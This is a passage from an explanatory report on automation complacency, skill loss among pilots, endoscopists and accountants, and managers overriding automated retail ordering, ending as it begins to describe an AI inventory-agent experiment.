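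Competing tasks also interfere with monitoring outside the laboratory. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, cites a study of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the most common situation awareness error, and distraction by another task was its most common cause. She also describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. In another experiment she reviews, with 40 students, those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring.

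Training that is more specific than telling people to be careful can help. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who had experienced rare automation failures in training checked the system's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always enough. Similarly, a purchasing department could occasionally put a wrong lead time into a practice version of its software, then show buyers which orders they should have questioned.

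Training also has to cover different kinds of error. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguished wrong advice from missing advice and tested how people responded when the automation first failed after repeatedly working correctly. A buyer can catch an inflated order by checking the software's suggestion, but has no suggestion to check when the software misses an order.

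### Keeping a person in the decision stage

The experiments give moderate support for keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over, and less for relying on an approval button. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people at an intermediate level of automation only had to consent to what the system had already chosen.

Ordering software could keep buyers involved in the choice by showing them the stock, incoming deliveries and forecast, and having them enter a quantity before it shows its own. If the two quantities differ widely, the buyer has a reason to look for an error. This takes more time, and in an ordinary week the buyer's quantity will often be worse than the software's. It makes most sense for the few items where a mistake is expensive, or where the company expects people to order by hand if the software fails.

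It is uncertain how far these findings apply to generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that such systems can automate all four stages of a task at once, whereas researchers established the classical effects with people trained for bounded tasks. Even the students in the laboratory had learned the task before the automation failed, but a buyer who has only ever supervised an AI agent may not have learned to do the buying themselves.

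## Skill loss in pilots, doctors and accountants

Skill degradation, the decline of an ability through lack of practice, takes longer than most laboratory experiments. So researchers have investigated Bainbridge's prediction of it by studying people who use automation every day at work. They have tested pilots without their flight computers and compared doctors' results before and after AI was introduced. At one accounting firm, they interviewed staff who had to do a task by hand again after software had done it for seven years.

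### Pilots without their flight computers

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and tracking the aircraft's position. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether the same happens to pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

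Researchers tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All 16 had learned to fly and navigate without automation. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management system.

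The pilots' control skills had held up fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 15% of assigned speeds when flying without the autopilot or flight director and 8% when the autopilot was flying, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

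The pilots did worse at navigation. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but they then lost track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one completed the exercise without such an error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument faults, then made instruments fail. All 16 pilots remarked on a faulty altimeter, but five did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed display gave false readings, much as on flight 447, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had practised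 handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular airline training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults, and the thinking tasks may have been harder than the control tasks. But the pilots had all trained in beacon navigation and no longer practised it, so loss through disuse is a plausible explanation.

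About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve these skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if their minds wander. However, a pilot who is easily distracted might make more errors even with intact skills. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 16 people.

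*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites two other studies that linked how well pilots fly by hand to recent practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to their recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total experience or the time since flight school. If the same holds in purchasing, a buyer with 20 years' experience who last calculated an order five years ago may be less ready to take over than a newer colleague who calculated one last week.

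Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills, which seems to contradict the 747 study. The studies may disagree mostly because they define errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 10 knots or 300 feet, so a pilot could become less precise without making a counted error. They did describe their pilots' control skills as somewhat rusty. Neither of the other two studies assigned pilots to practise more or less, so part of the link between practice and skill may arise because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often.

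### Doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Some AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen, and in randomised trials they have raised this rate by about eight percentage points.

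Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists performed when they worked without AI again. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system in late 2021. From then on, it was automatically on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. The 19 endoscopists in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

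In the three months or so before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size is uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are rare and the study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

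In this observational study, the researchers recorded what happened instead of assigning AI use at random. All the doctors started using AI at about the same time, and no comparable group went without it, so anything else that changed that winter could also have contributed to the drop. The AI-free days allow a fair comparison between examinations with and without AI, but both kinds took place after AI was introduced, so this comparison can't rule out other causes.

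Patients in the later period, for example, were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma in the later period. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

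The doctors may also have been busier. The study counted 795 examinations before the centres introduced AI and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, over periods of similar length. The later count leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre, so the actual number was higher. A doctor with more patients may have less time to look for growths, even if their skill hasn't changed.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them, and might return to normal after a reminder. In a letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved a shorter distance across the image when they had AI help. This fits a change of habit at least as well as a loss of ability. A change of habit also seems more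 plausible after only three months in doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If AI reliably finds growths, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The study cannot show whether the doctors improved at anything else.

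Published reactions differ on how much the result proves. A comment in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They added that if it is, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups may have become worse at working without it.

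### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed account of how people lose a skill, based on a study of an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers set out to learn how automation was affecting accountants and found that several experienced staff were struggling with a task they were legally responsible for.

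The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Companies spread the cost of an asset over several years (depreciation), but the accounts and the tax return may spread it differently. For a machine that costs €10,000, the accounts might deduct €2,000 a year for five years, while the tax rules allow 25% of the remaining value each year, or €2,500 in the first year and €1,875 in the second. The total deductions then differ by €500 after one year and €375 after two. If nobody tracks such differences, they can build up over the years until their source is hard to find.

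In 2008 the firm bought software that did this work. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures and filled in the tax forms. Errors became rarer, the tax office asked fewer questions, and the accountants had more time for other work.

The firm had taken some precautions. The software could display explanations of its calculations, its maker offered training, and one accountant was assigned to follow rule changes and teach the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled that she often stopped listening during the training. They sent the software's reports to the tax office without examining them. When the office asked a question, one accountant copied the answer the software suggested.

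In 2015 managers decided to move everything to one central accounting system. They did not realise how much the old software did, and the new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountant who had been teaching the others left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and the firm's clients began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, which the old software had done automatically, and some of the accountants had not known that anyone needed to.

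The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors. To relearn the work, the accountants studied old client records and the software's manual, tried to reconstruct the software's calculations in spreadsheets, and asked colleagues in other departments about tax law. Managers also made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to withdraw the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

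Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. Relying on the software made the work easier, and because nothing went wrong, the accountants paid less attention. As they forgot how to do the task by hand, they had more reason to rely on the software. Managers also saw good results, so they had no reason to enforce training that seemed unnecessary. Even the software's explanations may have encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could look things up when they needed to.

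The evidence comes from interviews at one firm, mostly held after the event, and only four of the employees had lost skills. The researchers did not test anyone's ability before or after. Any change of software causes some disruption, so not every difficulty is evidence of lost skills. But disruption alone does not explain why accountants were unaware of a step in work they were responsible for.

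The software may still have been worth having. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager continued to consider it highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The study does not compare the time saved over seven years with the cost of the errors and retraining.

Of the professions studied here, accounting is the closest to purchasing. In both, software does a calculation for which a person remains responsible, and a mistake may go unnoticed for months. Suppose a company's ordering software adds a week to the work glove supplier's lead time every August, when the factory closes for holidays, and nobody in the department remembers the setting. If the company moves to a new system without it, each August order will look normal, but the gloves will run out in September. Before replacing such software, a company needs to find out everything it does, which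 even the people who use it every day may not know.

### Skills that people never acquire

Two of the accountants had joined the department at about the time the software arrived. They could handle standard cases but never learned the finer points as well as a colleague with longer experience. That colleague had forgotten some of what she once knew, so "skill loss" describes her case more accurately than theirs.

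Shen and Tamkin's experiment *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) concerns this failure to learn. According to Gan and Gan, it shows that AI help can affect how people learn to use a programming library (a collection of ready-made code), and that the outcome depends on how they use the help. The experiment studied people learning something new, so it does not measure how quickly experts decline after years of working with AI.

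An expert who has become rusty may need only a refresher, whereas someone who never learned the task needs a full course and practice on real cases. Casner and colleagues warn that their finding about control skills depends on pilots mastering those skills first, and that a change in initial training could invalidate it. For the same reason, the finding may not apply to buyers who have only ever supervised an AI agent.

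Researchers also need different tests for skill loss and failure to learn. To detect a loss, they have to measure the same person's skill before and after. To detect a failure to learn, they can compare beginners who learn with AI help to those who learn without it. A single test of a buyer's ability to order by hand may reveal a weakness, but not whether the buyer lost the skill or never learned it.

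### Why a better checker can leave weaker reserves

People at the accounting firm became complacent, but Gan and Gan argue that human skill can decline even in an organisation that foresees the loss and weighs every cost correctly. They model mathematically an organisation that uses an automated checker and human reviewers to look for errors. The organisation knows that the checker will sometimes fail, and decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice.

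In the model, evidence from three sources adds up: basic evidence available to anyone, the reviewers' skill, and the checker. The organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of the items that contain no error. This gives a formula for the share of errors it detects, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

Share detected = Φ(√(basic evidence + human skill + checker) − 1.645)

In this illustration, basic evidence is 0.25. With a weak checker worth 2.25, raising human skill from 0 to 1 increases detection from about 47% to 59%. With a strong checker worth 16, the same increase in skill raises detection only from about 99.1% to 99.4%. Practice costs the same in both cases but improves detection much less with the strong checker, so the organisation pays for less of it. Skill would still be very valuable if the strong checker failed, but after a period in which it works, the chance that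 it fails in the next is only 3%.

The table shows simulated results for three checkers after each has worked for a long time and then failed. Gan and Gan chose the costs and rates for illustration instead of estimating them from a real organisation.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
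|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation detects almost every error until the checker fails, and then misses almost four in five. The organisation has kept a little training but no routine practice. It recovers most of its ability within ten periods because it starts retraining people immediately.

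The organisation has not made a mistake by its own standard, because over a long history that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest, and its total costs are lower with the best one. The result is unacceptable only if the organisation needs a certain level of detection at all times. In the illustration, guaranteeing that reviewers can always detect at least half the errors adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers, but adds about 15% with the best one.

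Reviewers can also compensate by being more suspicious. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, detection just after the best checker fails rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. A purchasing department would then hold many more orders for a second look until the software works again. The delay would be tolerable for an order of gloves, but less so for a part that a factory needs that night.

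The model depends on the checker being a substitute for skill, so that a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working. But if only an expert can interpret a sophisticated checker's output, improving the checker could give the organisation more reason to train experts. To find out what happens in practice, Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to an organisation's teams in random order and repeatedly testing each team without it. Comparing teams that have the checker with teams still waiting for it would separate its effect from other changes over time, which the colonoscopy study could not do.

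Their other calculation concerns how much skill an organisation needs at the moment of failure. It does not depend on why skill declined. Suppose the organisation needs a capability of 1, measured in any suitable unit, and loses 10% of its capability each period. New training takes four periods to have any effect. If the organisation starts with exactly 1, its capability falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, and it fails to meet its own requirement in all of them. To still have 1 in the last period before training helps, it must start with more:

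Required starting stock = 1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

This figure is also hypothetical, since nobody has measured such a rate of loss for buyers or accountants. An organisation would need less in reserve if people already in training finished sooner, if outside experts could help, or if doing the work by hand restored some skill straight away. The accounting firm had too little skill left when it withdrew its software, and needed help from its former supplier's consultants.

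### Rules that require practice

Some regulators set the amount of practice themselves instead of leaving it to employers. The table uses Gan and Gan's descriptions to compare two binding US rules with the advice on manual flying from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

| Who | What they have to do | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | Work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter | They must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming |
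| Airline pilots | Make three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days | They may not serve as pilots on that type |
| Airline pilots, for manual flying | The FAA encourages airlines to include it in ordinary flights and training | Nothing, because this is only advice |

A count of shifts or landings does not show that someone can handle a failure. A reactor operator could spend every required shift watching a plant run normally and get little practice with faults. The nuclear rules address this by also requiring an annual operating test and annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. Three landings in 90 days help maintain a pilot's handling of the aircraft but do much less for navigation and fault diagnosis, which gave the pilots in Casner's study the most trouble.

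The FAA issued its advice on manual flying in 2013, after an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the agency, criticised it for having no process to ensure that pilots who trained to use and monitor automation also remained proficient in manual flying. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so nobody could tell whether airlines had followed the advice or whether it had worked.

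Gan and Gan suggest adapting the nuclear rules to people who check AI's work. Each reviewer would do a minimum amount of checking without the automated aid, take regular tests on cases with known errors, and work under supervision for a while after falling below the minimum. The organisation would base that minimum on how many errors its reviewers must be able to catch, instead of choosing a number of hours. It would also count false alarms in the tests, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

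A purchasing department could do this on a small scale. Every quarter, each buyer could calculate the quantities for 20 past orders from stock records and sales figures, without seeing the software's answers, and then look for planted errors in another 20 orders that the software had prepared. This would take perhaps a day. It would be worthwhile for a company whose production stops if a part runs out, but excessive for one that could repeat last week's orders while the software was down.

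## Managers who override automated ordering in retail

A buyer who can still calculate an order by hand will probably do so even when the software is working. An override is any change a person makes to the system's decision or recommendation, including rejecting it. Override rates vary widely. Petropoulos (2016) cites an organisation where planners adjusted 91% of the forecasts that researchers examined. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports that planners at a major European grocery retailer changed only about 5% of an AI system's forecasts, and that only half of their changes improved accuracy.

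These rates don't show whether the company made more money. If a shop drops a product on the software's advice, nobody can see how much of it the shop would have sold. A company can find out by experiment, ignoring a random selection of overrides and following the rest.

### Two experiments in car-parts retail

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a US retailer of replacement car parts. Customers whose cars have broken down won't wait for a back order, but each store has limited shelf space and a typical part sells slowly. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store, using data such as local car registrations and the weather, and recommended removing poor sellers. The retailer's merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half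 of these recommendations.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a retailer that tested whether its merchants overrode the software out of pride or because they had information it lacked. For 12 months, the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profitability by more than 23% for new, growth-stage parts, but most parts were mature or declining, and the overrides lost money on those.

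Five years later, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reported the opposite average result. Merchants at a spare parts chain could change the demand forecast, which an inventory algorithm then used to make stock decisions. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The paper's web appendix covers 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers. On average, a product was added to about five stores and removed from about 21.

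| | Removal experiment (2020) | Forecast experiment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a part | The forecast behind the decision |
| What the retailer compared | Stores that followed overrides and stores that ignored them | Products whose forecasts merchants could change and products left to the software |
| Number of products | More than 30,000 | 17,476 |
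| Average effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| New products | Gain of more than 23% | Gain |
| Older products | Loss | Gain for the high-margin half, no clear effect for the rest |

Both experiments may have involved the same retailer. They took place in the same industry and shared two researchers, and George Mason University reported in 2021 that those researchers were planning more experiments with the first retailer. But the published abstracts don't name the company.

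### Whether the point of intervention explains the difference

In principle, it shouldn't matter whether a person changes the forecast or the order. Rekik (2017) shows mathematically, for a simple ordering problem, that adjusting an order is equivalent to calculating a new one from a corrected estimate of demand. Suppose the buyer of work gloves learns that a customer who takes 20 boxes a week is leaving. If the buyer lowers the forecast from 200 to 180, the software reduces the order from 250 boxes to 170. The buyer could get the same result by typing in 170 directly.

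A buyer who expects weekly demand to fall by 20 may subtract only 20 from the order, forgetting that it has to cover four weeks. If the buyer edits the forecast instead, they only have to enter the expected change in demand, and the software calculates the order. Car-parts merchants may likewise know more about future demand than about how best to use shelf space in hundreds of stores.

Changing the forecast also has a drawback, because the formula multiplies any mistake the buyer makes, such as raising the forecast for a promotion the software has already counted. Planners at the European grocer made this kind of mistake, overcompensating for discounts and weather that the AI system had already accounted for.

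The two experiments cannot show how much the point of intervention matters, because each compared one kind of override with no override, and they also differed in other ways. In the removal experiment, merchants responded to a list of parts to drop. They could override it only by keeping a part, so merchants who were too attached to their products could err only in that direction. In the forecast experiment, merchants could move the figure up or down, and the resulting decisions included adding parts to stores. The software may also have changed between the two experiments.

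Product mix probably doesn't explain the difference. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the forecast experiment, about 3%, were in their growth stage. Merchants also raised profits on established products with high margins, whereas in the removal experiment they lost money on mature and declining ones. Something about the task, the software or the merchants must have changed the result for older products. The point of intervention is a plausible cause, but to test it a retailer would have to randomly assign products to groups where merchants can change the forecast, the decision, or neither.

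*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes another way to combine the two, in which the algorithm learns from past results how much weight to give a person's judgement. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this method produced more accurate forecasts than letting people adjust the software's output or using their judgement as an input. But more accurate forecasts don't guarantee more profit. In the forecast experiment, merchants' changes raised profits more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although accuracy improved by about the same amount for both.

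### What the merchants knew

Private information is relevant information that a person has and the software lacks. For car parts, much of it comes from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealership, which buys parts directly from the manufacturer. A supplier can therefore see demand for a new part before independent retailers have sold any. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers talked about this demand all the time. The software had neither this information nor any sales history for a new part, which would explain why overrides helped new products in both experiments.

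Private information has to be good enough to outweigh the errors people introduce. Kesavan and colleagues test this by comparing merchants' adjustments with the software's errors, meaning its forecast minus actual demand. If merchants lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low, the adjustments and the errors have a negative covariance. But the adjustments also vary for reasons unrelated to demand, which makes the forecast noisier. The net effect is:

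Change in error variance = variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of adjustments and errors

= 2,361.16 + 2 × (−2,064.82) = −1,768.48

The result is negative, so the merchants removed more error than they added. If the covariance had been −1,000, they would have made the forecasts worse, even though they would still have tended to correct in the right direction.

Kesavan and colleagues interpret the reduction as evidence that merchants had private information. Merchants could also have learned to spot the software's recurring mistakes, such as always expecting too much demand for one kind of part. Engineers could correct such mistakes using data the company already has. The calculation shows that merchants corrected errors, but not how they knew about them.

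The benefits varied widely between products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by their gross margin in the previous year and divided them into ten equal groups. Merchants clearly raised profits in the top three groups, which earned about 91% of the gross margin, but clearly reduced profits in two of the lower groups. If they had reviewed only the top three groups, the company would have gained about 7% more than it did when they reviewed everything, for less than a third of the work. The 7% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers identified the best groups from the same results they used to calculate the gain.

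Merchants also changed forecasts for products where they couldn't help. They changed the forecast for 82% of established products with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. The changes to high-margin products were a little larger, and the merchants may also have thought about them more carefully.

### Costs that the software leaves out

A person can also improve on a recommendation without better information about demand if the software is optimizing for the wrong goal. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. Store managers consistently moved part of the recommended orders from peak days to quieter ones.

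Ordering goods earlier than recommended was a mistake by the system's criteria, because the goods sit in the store for longer. But the system did not account for the cost of handling goods in the store or the extra sales from keeping more products in stock. Suppose it recommends 600 cases for Friday and 200 for Tuesday, and the staff can shelve 400 a day. If the manager moves 200 of Friday's cases to Tuesday, the staff can shelve everything without overtime, and the shelves are fuller before the weekend.

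The managers' changes depended on facts the chain could measure, such as how much shelf space an item had and how large a case was compared with the item's daily sales. Van Donselaar and colleagues therefore built a method that learned from the managers' behaviour and adjusted the system's recommendations automatically. The method spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. A company that forbade the overrides would have lost the information the method used to improve on the managers' ordering.

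*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun et al., 2022) describes a comparable problem in the warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. An algorithm specified which box packers should use and the order in which they should pack the items. It was designed to fill each box as fully as possible, but packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, often by choosing a larger box. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too intricate, or the packers couldn't or wouldn't follow them exactly. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

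The researchers trained a program to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and had the algorithm recommend a larger one from the start rather than telling packers to comply. Alibaba assigned orders at random to the old or new algorithm. Among the packages the program had picked out, packers still moved 23.8% to larger boxes under the new algorithm, down from 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

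### Small and large adjustments

The size of an override partly indicates whether the person had a good reason for it. In 2009 Robert Fildes and three co-authors published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were also less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

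A glove buyer who cuts the forecast by half has probably heard news, such as that a customer's factory is closing. One who changes it from 200 boxes to 205 may only be reacting to last week's sales, which the software has already counted. A company could refuse adjustments below some minimum size, or ask for a reason. It shouldn't encourage buyers to make bigger changes, because the large adjustments in the study probably worked better due to the information behind them. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on four case studies and a survey of 149 forecasters, also recommends limiting adjustments.

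Extra information can also mislead people. In two later experiments, Fildes and co-authors gave forecasters the software's forecast, the average increase in sales from past promotions, and further details about the coming promotion. The forecasters gave the average too little weight and misinterpreted the details. So a planner can have a good reason to adjust a forecast but still change it by the wrong amount.

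### Incentives and algorithm aversion

People may also override a good recommendation because they, or someone they want to please, would benefit from a different decision. Jen Choi and three co-authors studied how managers at another unnamed US car-parts retailer, or possibly the same one, chose which products its stores would stock. They report in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* that managers overrode 48% of the software's recommendations. About four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably unjustified.

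Some of the stores belonged to the company and others to independent owners. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for both, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with only 7% for company stores. Independent owners were more careful with cash and suspected that the software was a way to sell them more parts. To accommodate them, managers often left out parts that would probably have sold. However, an owner who is short of cash may have good reason to hold less stock even if the retailer would profit from more, so calling the override an error means judging it by the retailer's interests.

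Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. In one form, people who see both make mistakes lose confidence in the algorithm faster. Dietvorst's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* suggests that people particularly dislike being unable to intervene when they suspect the algorithm is wrong. They may be more willing to use it if they can alter its answers slightly. Poor changes reduce accuracy, but perhaps by less than if people ignored the algorithm.

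Algorithm aversion is not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional buyers may behave differently because they have their own expertise and perhaps a job to defend, but a high override rate alone is not evidence of aversion.

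Managers don't necessarily override automated orders when it would help most. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, based on a field experiment with store managers, describes a "compliance trap" in which managers departed from the algorithm's recommendations more when it was precise than when it was imprecise. It suggests that managers trust themselves with easy forecasts and turn to the algorithm for hard ones. But their knowledge adds little to easy forecasts and would be most valuable for hard ones.

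### How a company could tell the causes apart

A company can start by recording every override's direction, size and stated reason, along with the recommendation it replaced. If buyers have information the software lacks, their adjustments should offset its errors, especially for new products or suppliers they talk to often. If the company gives the software that information, for example by entering suppliers' early sales figures, the buyers' advantage should shrink.

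If misaligned incentives are behind the overrides, managers should tend to override in the direction those incentives favor, as they did for the independent stores. To check, the company could change the incentive for some stores but not others, for example by supplying some independent stores on consignment, so that the owners pay for parts only after selling them. If managers then stopped cutting those stores' stock, the owners' worries about cash would be the likely cause of the earlier cuts.

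To test for aversion, the company could show buyers identical recommendations, randomly label them as coming from the software or from an experienced colleague, and explain the exercise afterwards. The information and incentives would be the same in both cases, so if buyers rejected more of the "software" recommendations, the label must be responsible. Explaining the software's reasoning to overcome aversion can backfire. In a fashion company's field experiment, described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms*, staff who felt very uncertain accepted more recommendations from a model they couldn't interpret than from one they could, and performed better with the uninterpretable model.

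None of these tests measures what the overrides cost. To measure that, the company has to block some of them at random, as the car-parts retailer did. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes two similar experiments on prices at the German online fashion retailer Zalando, with more than 700,000 products. In one of them, Zalando blocked overrides that were likely to perform poorly according to a profit forecast. Starting this way is cheaper than blocking overrides at random across the whole range, but it can't show whether the remaining overrides are worthwhile.

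A company may have reason to keep overrides even if they lose money on average. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes an automatic pricing failure that put thousands of products on sale for a penny and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A year-long experiment may include no such failure, in which case its average leaves out much of the value of being able to stop the software.

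### When demand changed in spring 2020

When the first Covid-19 lockdowns began in March 2020, demand for some goods rose sharply within days and demand for others collapsed. Ordering software that forecasts from past sales had no data from comparable weeks. It was also working as designed, so it had no fault to report. Planners therefore had to realise for themselves that they needed to take over, as crews do in many automation surprises.

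By March 2020, Amazon had moved much of its forecasting and ordering from retail staff to software. On 17 March, it told suppliers and independent sellers that its US and European warehouses would accept only household staples, medical supplies and other products in high demand until 5 April. It began to readmit other goods in mid-April, about four weeks after the announcement, with limits on quantities. The restriction freed space and labour for staples, but customers waited weeks for many other products, and sellers who depended on Amazon's warehouses could not restock those products.

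People at Amazon took over deciding which goods had priority, so they did not have to correct orders one by one. A rule for whole categories was quick to apply, but it also held back individual products that customers badly needed. No comparable warehouse carried on as usual, so nobody can say how much the intervention improved supply.

Smaller companies had fewer people who could repair the software. In May 2020, Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review on a company supplying sauces and condiments to shops in India. The company needed outside help to fix its automated stock management after bulk orders pushed sales far from the system's forecasts. Heaven didn't report how long the repair took or how it affected sales.

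Planners also have to decide when to return control to the software and what to do with the sales records from the shock. Suppose panic buying triples glove sales for a few weeks in March. If nobody marks those weeks as exceptional, the software may treat them as a seasonal peak and forecast 600 boxes a week the following March. With the same stock and deliveries as before, it would order 1,850 boxes instead of 250.

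## An inventory experiment that compared approving with guiding an AI agent

Retail managers usually override ordering software one forecast or one order at a time. A company can also let an AI agent place the orders while a person gives it general instructions every few weeks. Robert Boute and Jan Van Mieghem, in *Digital Operations* (2021), distinguish human control, in which people make the operating decisions, from human oversight, in which they supervise a system that makes them. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared the two in an inventory game. Players who set every order after seeing an agent's advice earned more than players who guided an agent that ordered by itself.

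### The game and the critical fractile

The player manages the stock of one product over a series of periods, such as weeks. Each period, the player sees the stock, past demand, the orders that have arrived, the date and a description of the product, then chooses how much to order. Customers who find the shelf empty don't come back for the item later, and unsold goods stay in stock. The player knows the promised lead time, but some orders arrive late or never, and the player isn't told when an order is lost.

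The profit for each period depends on the profit margin per unit (p) and the cost of holding a unit until the next period (h):

Profit = p × units sold − h × units left over

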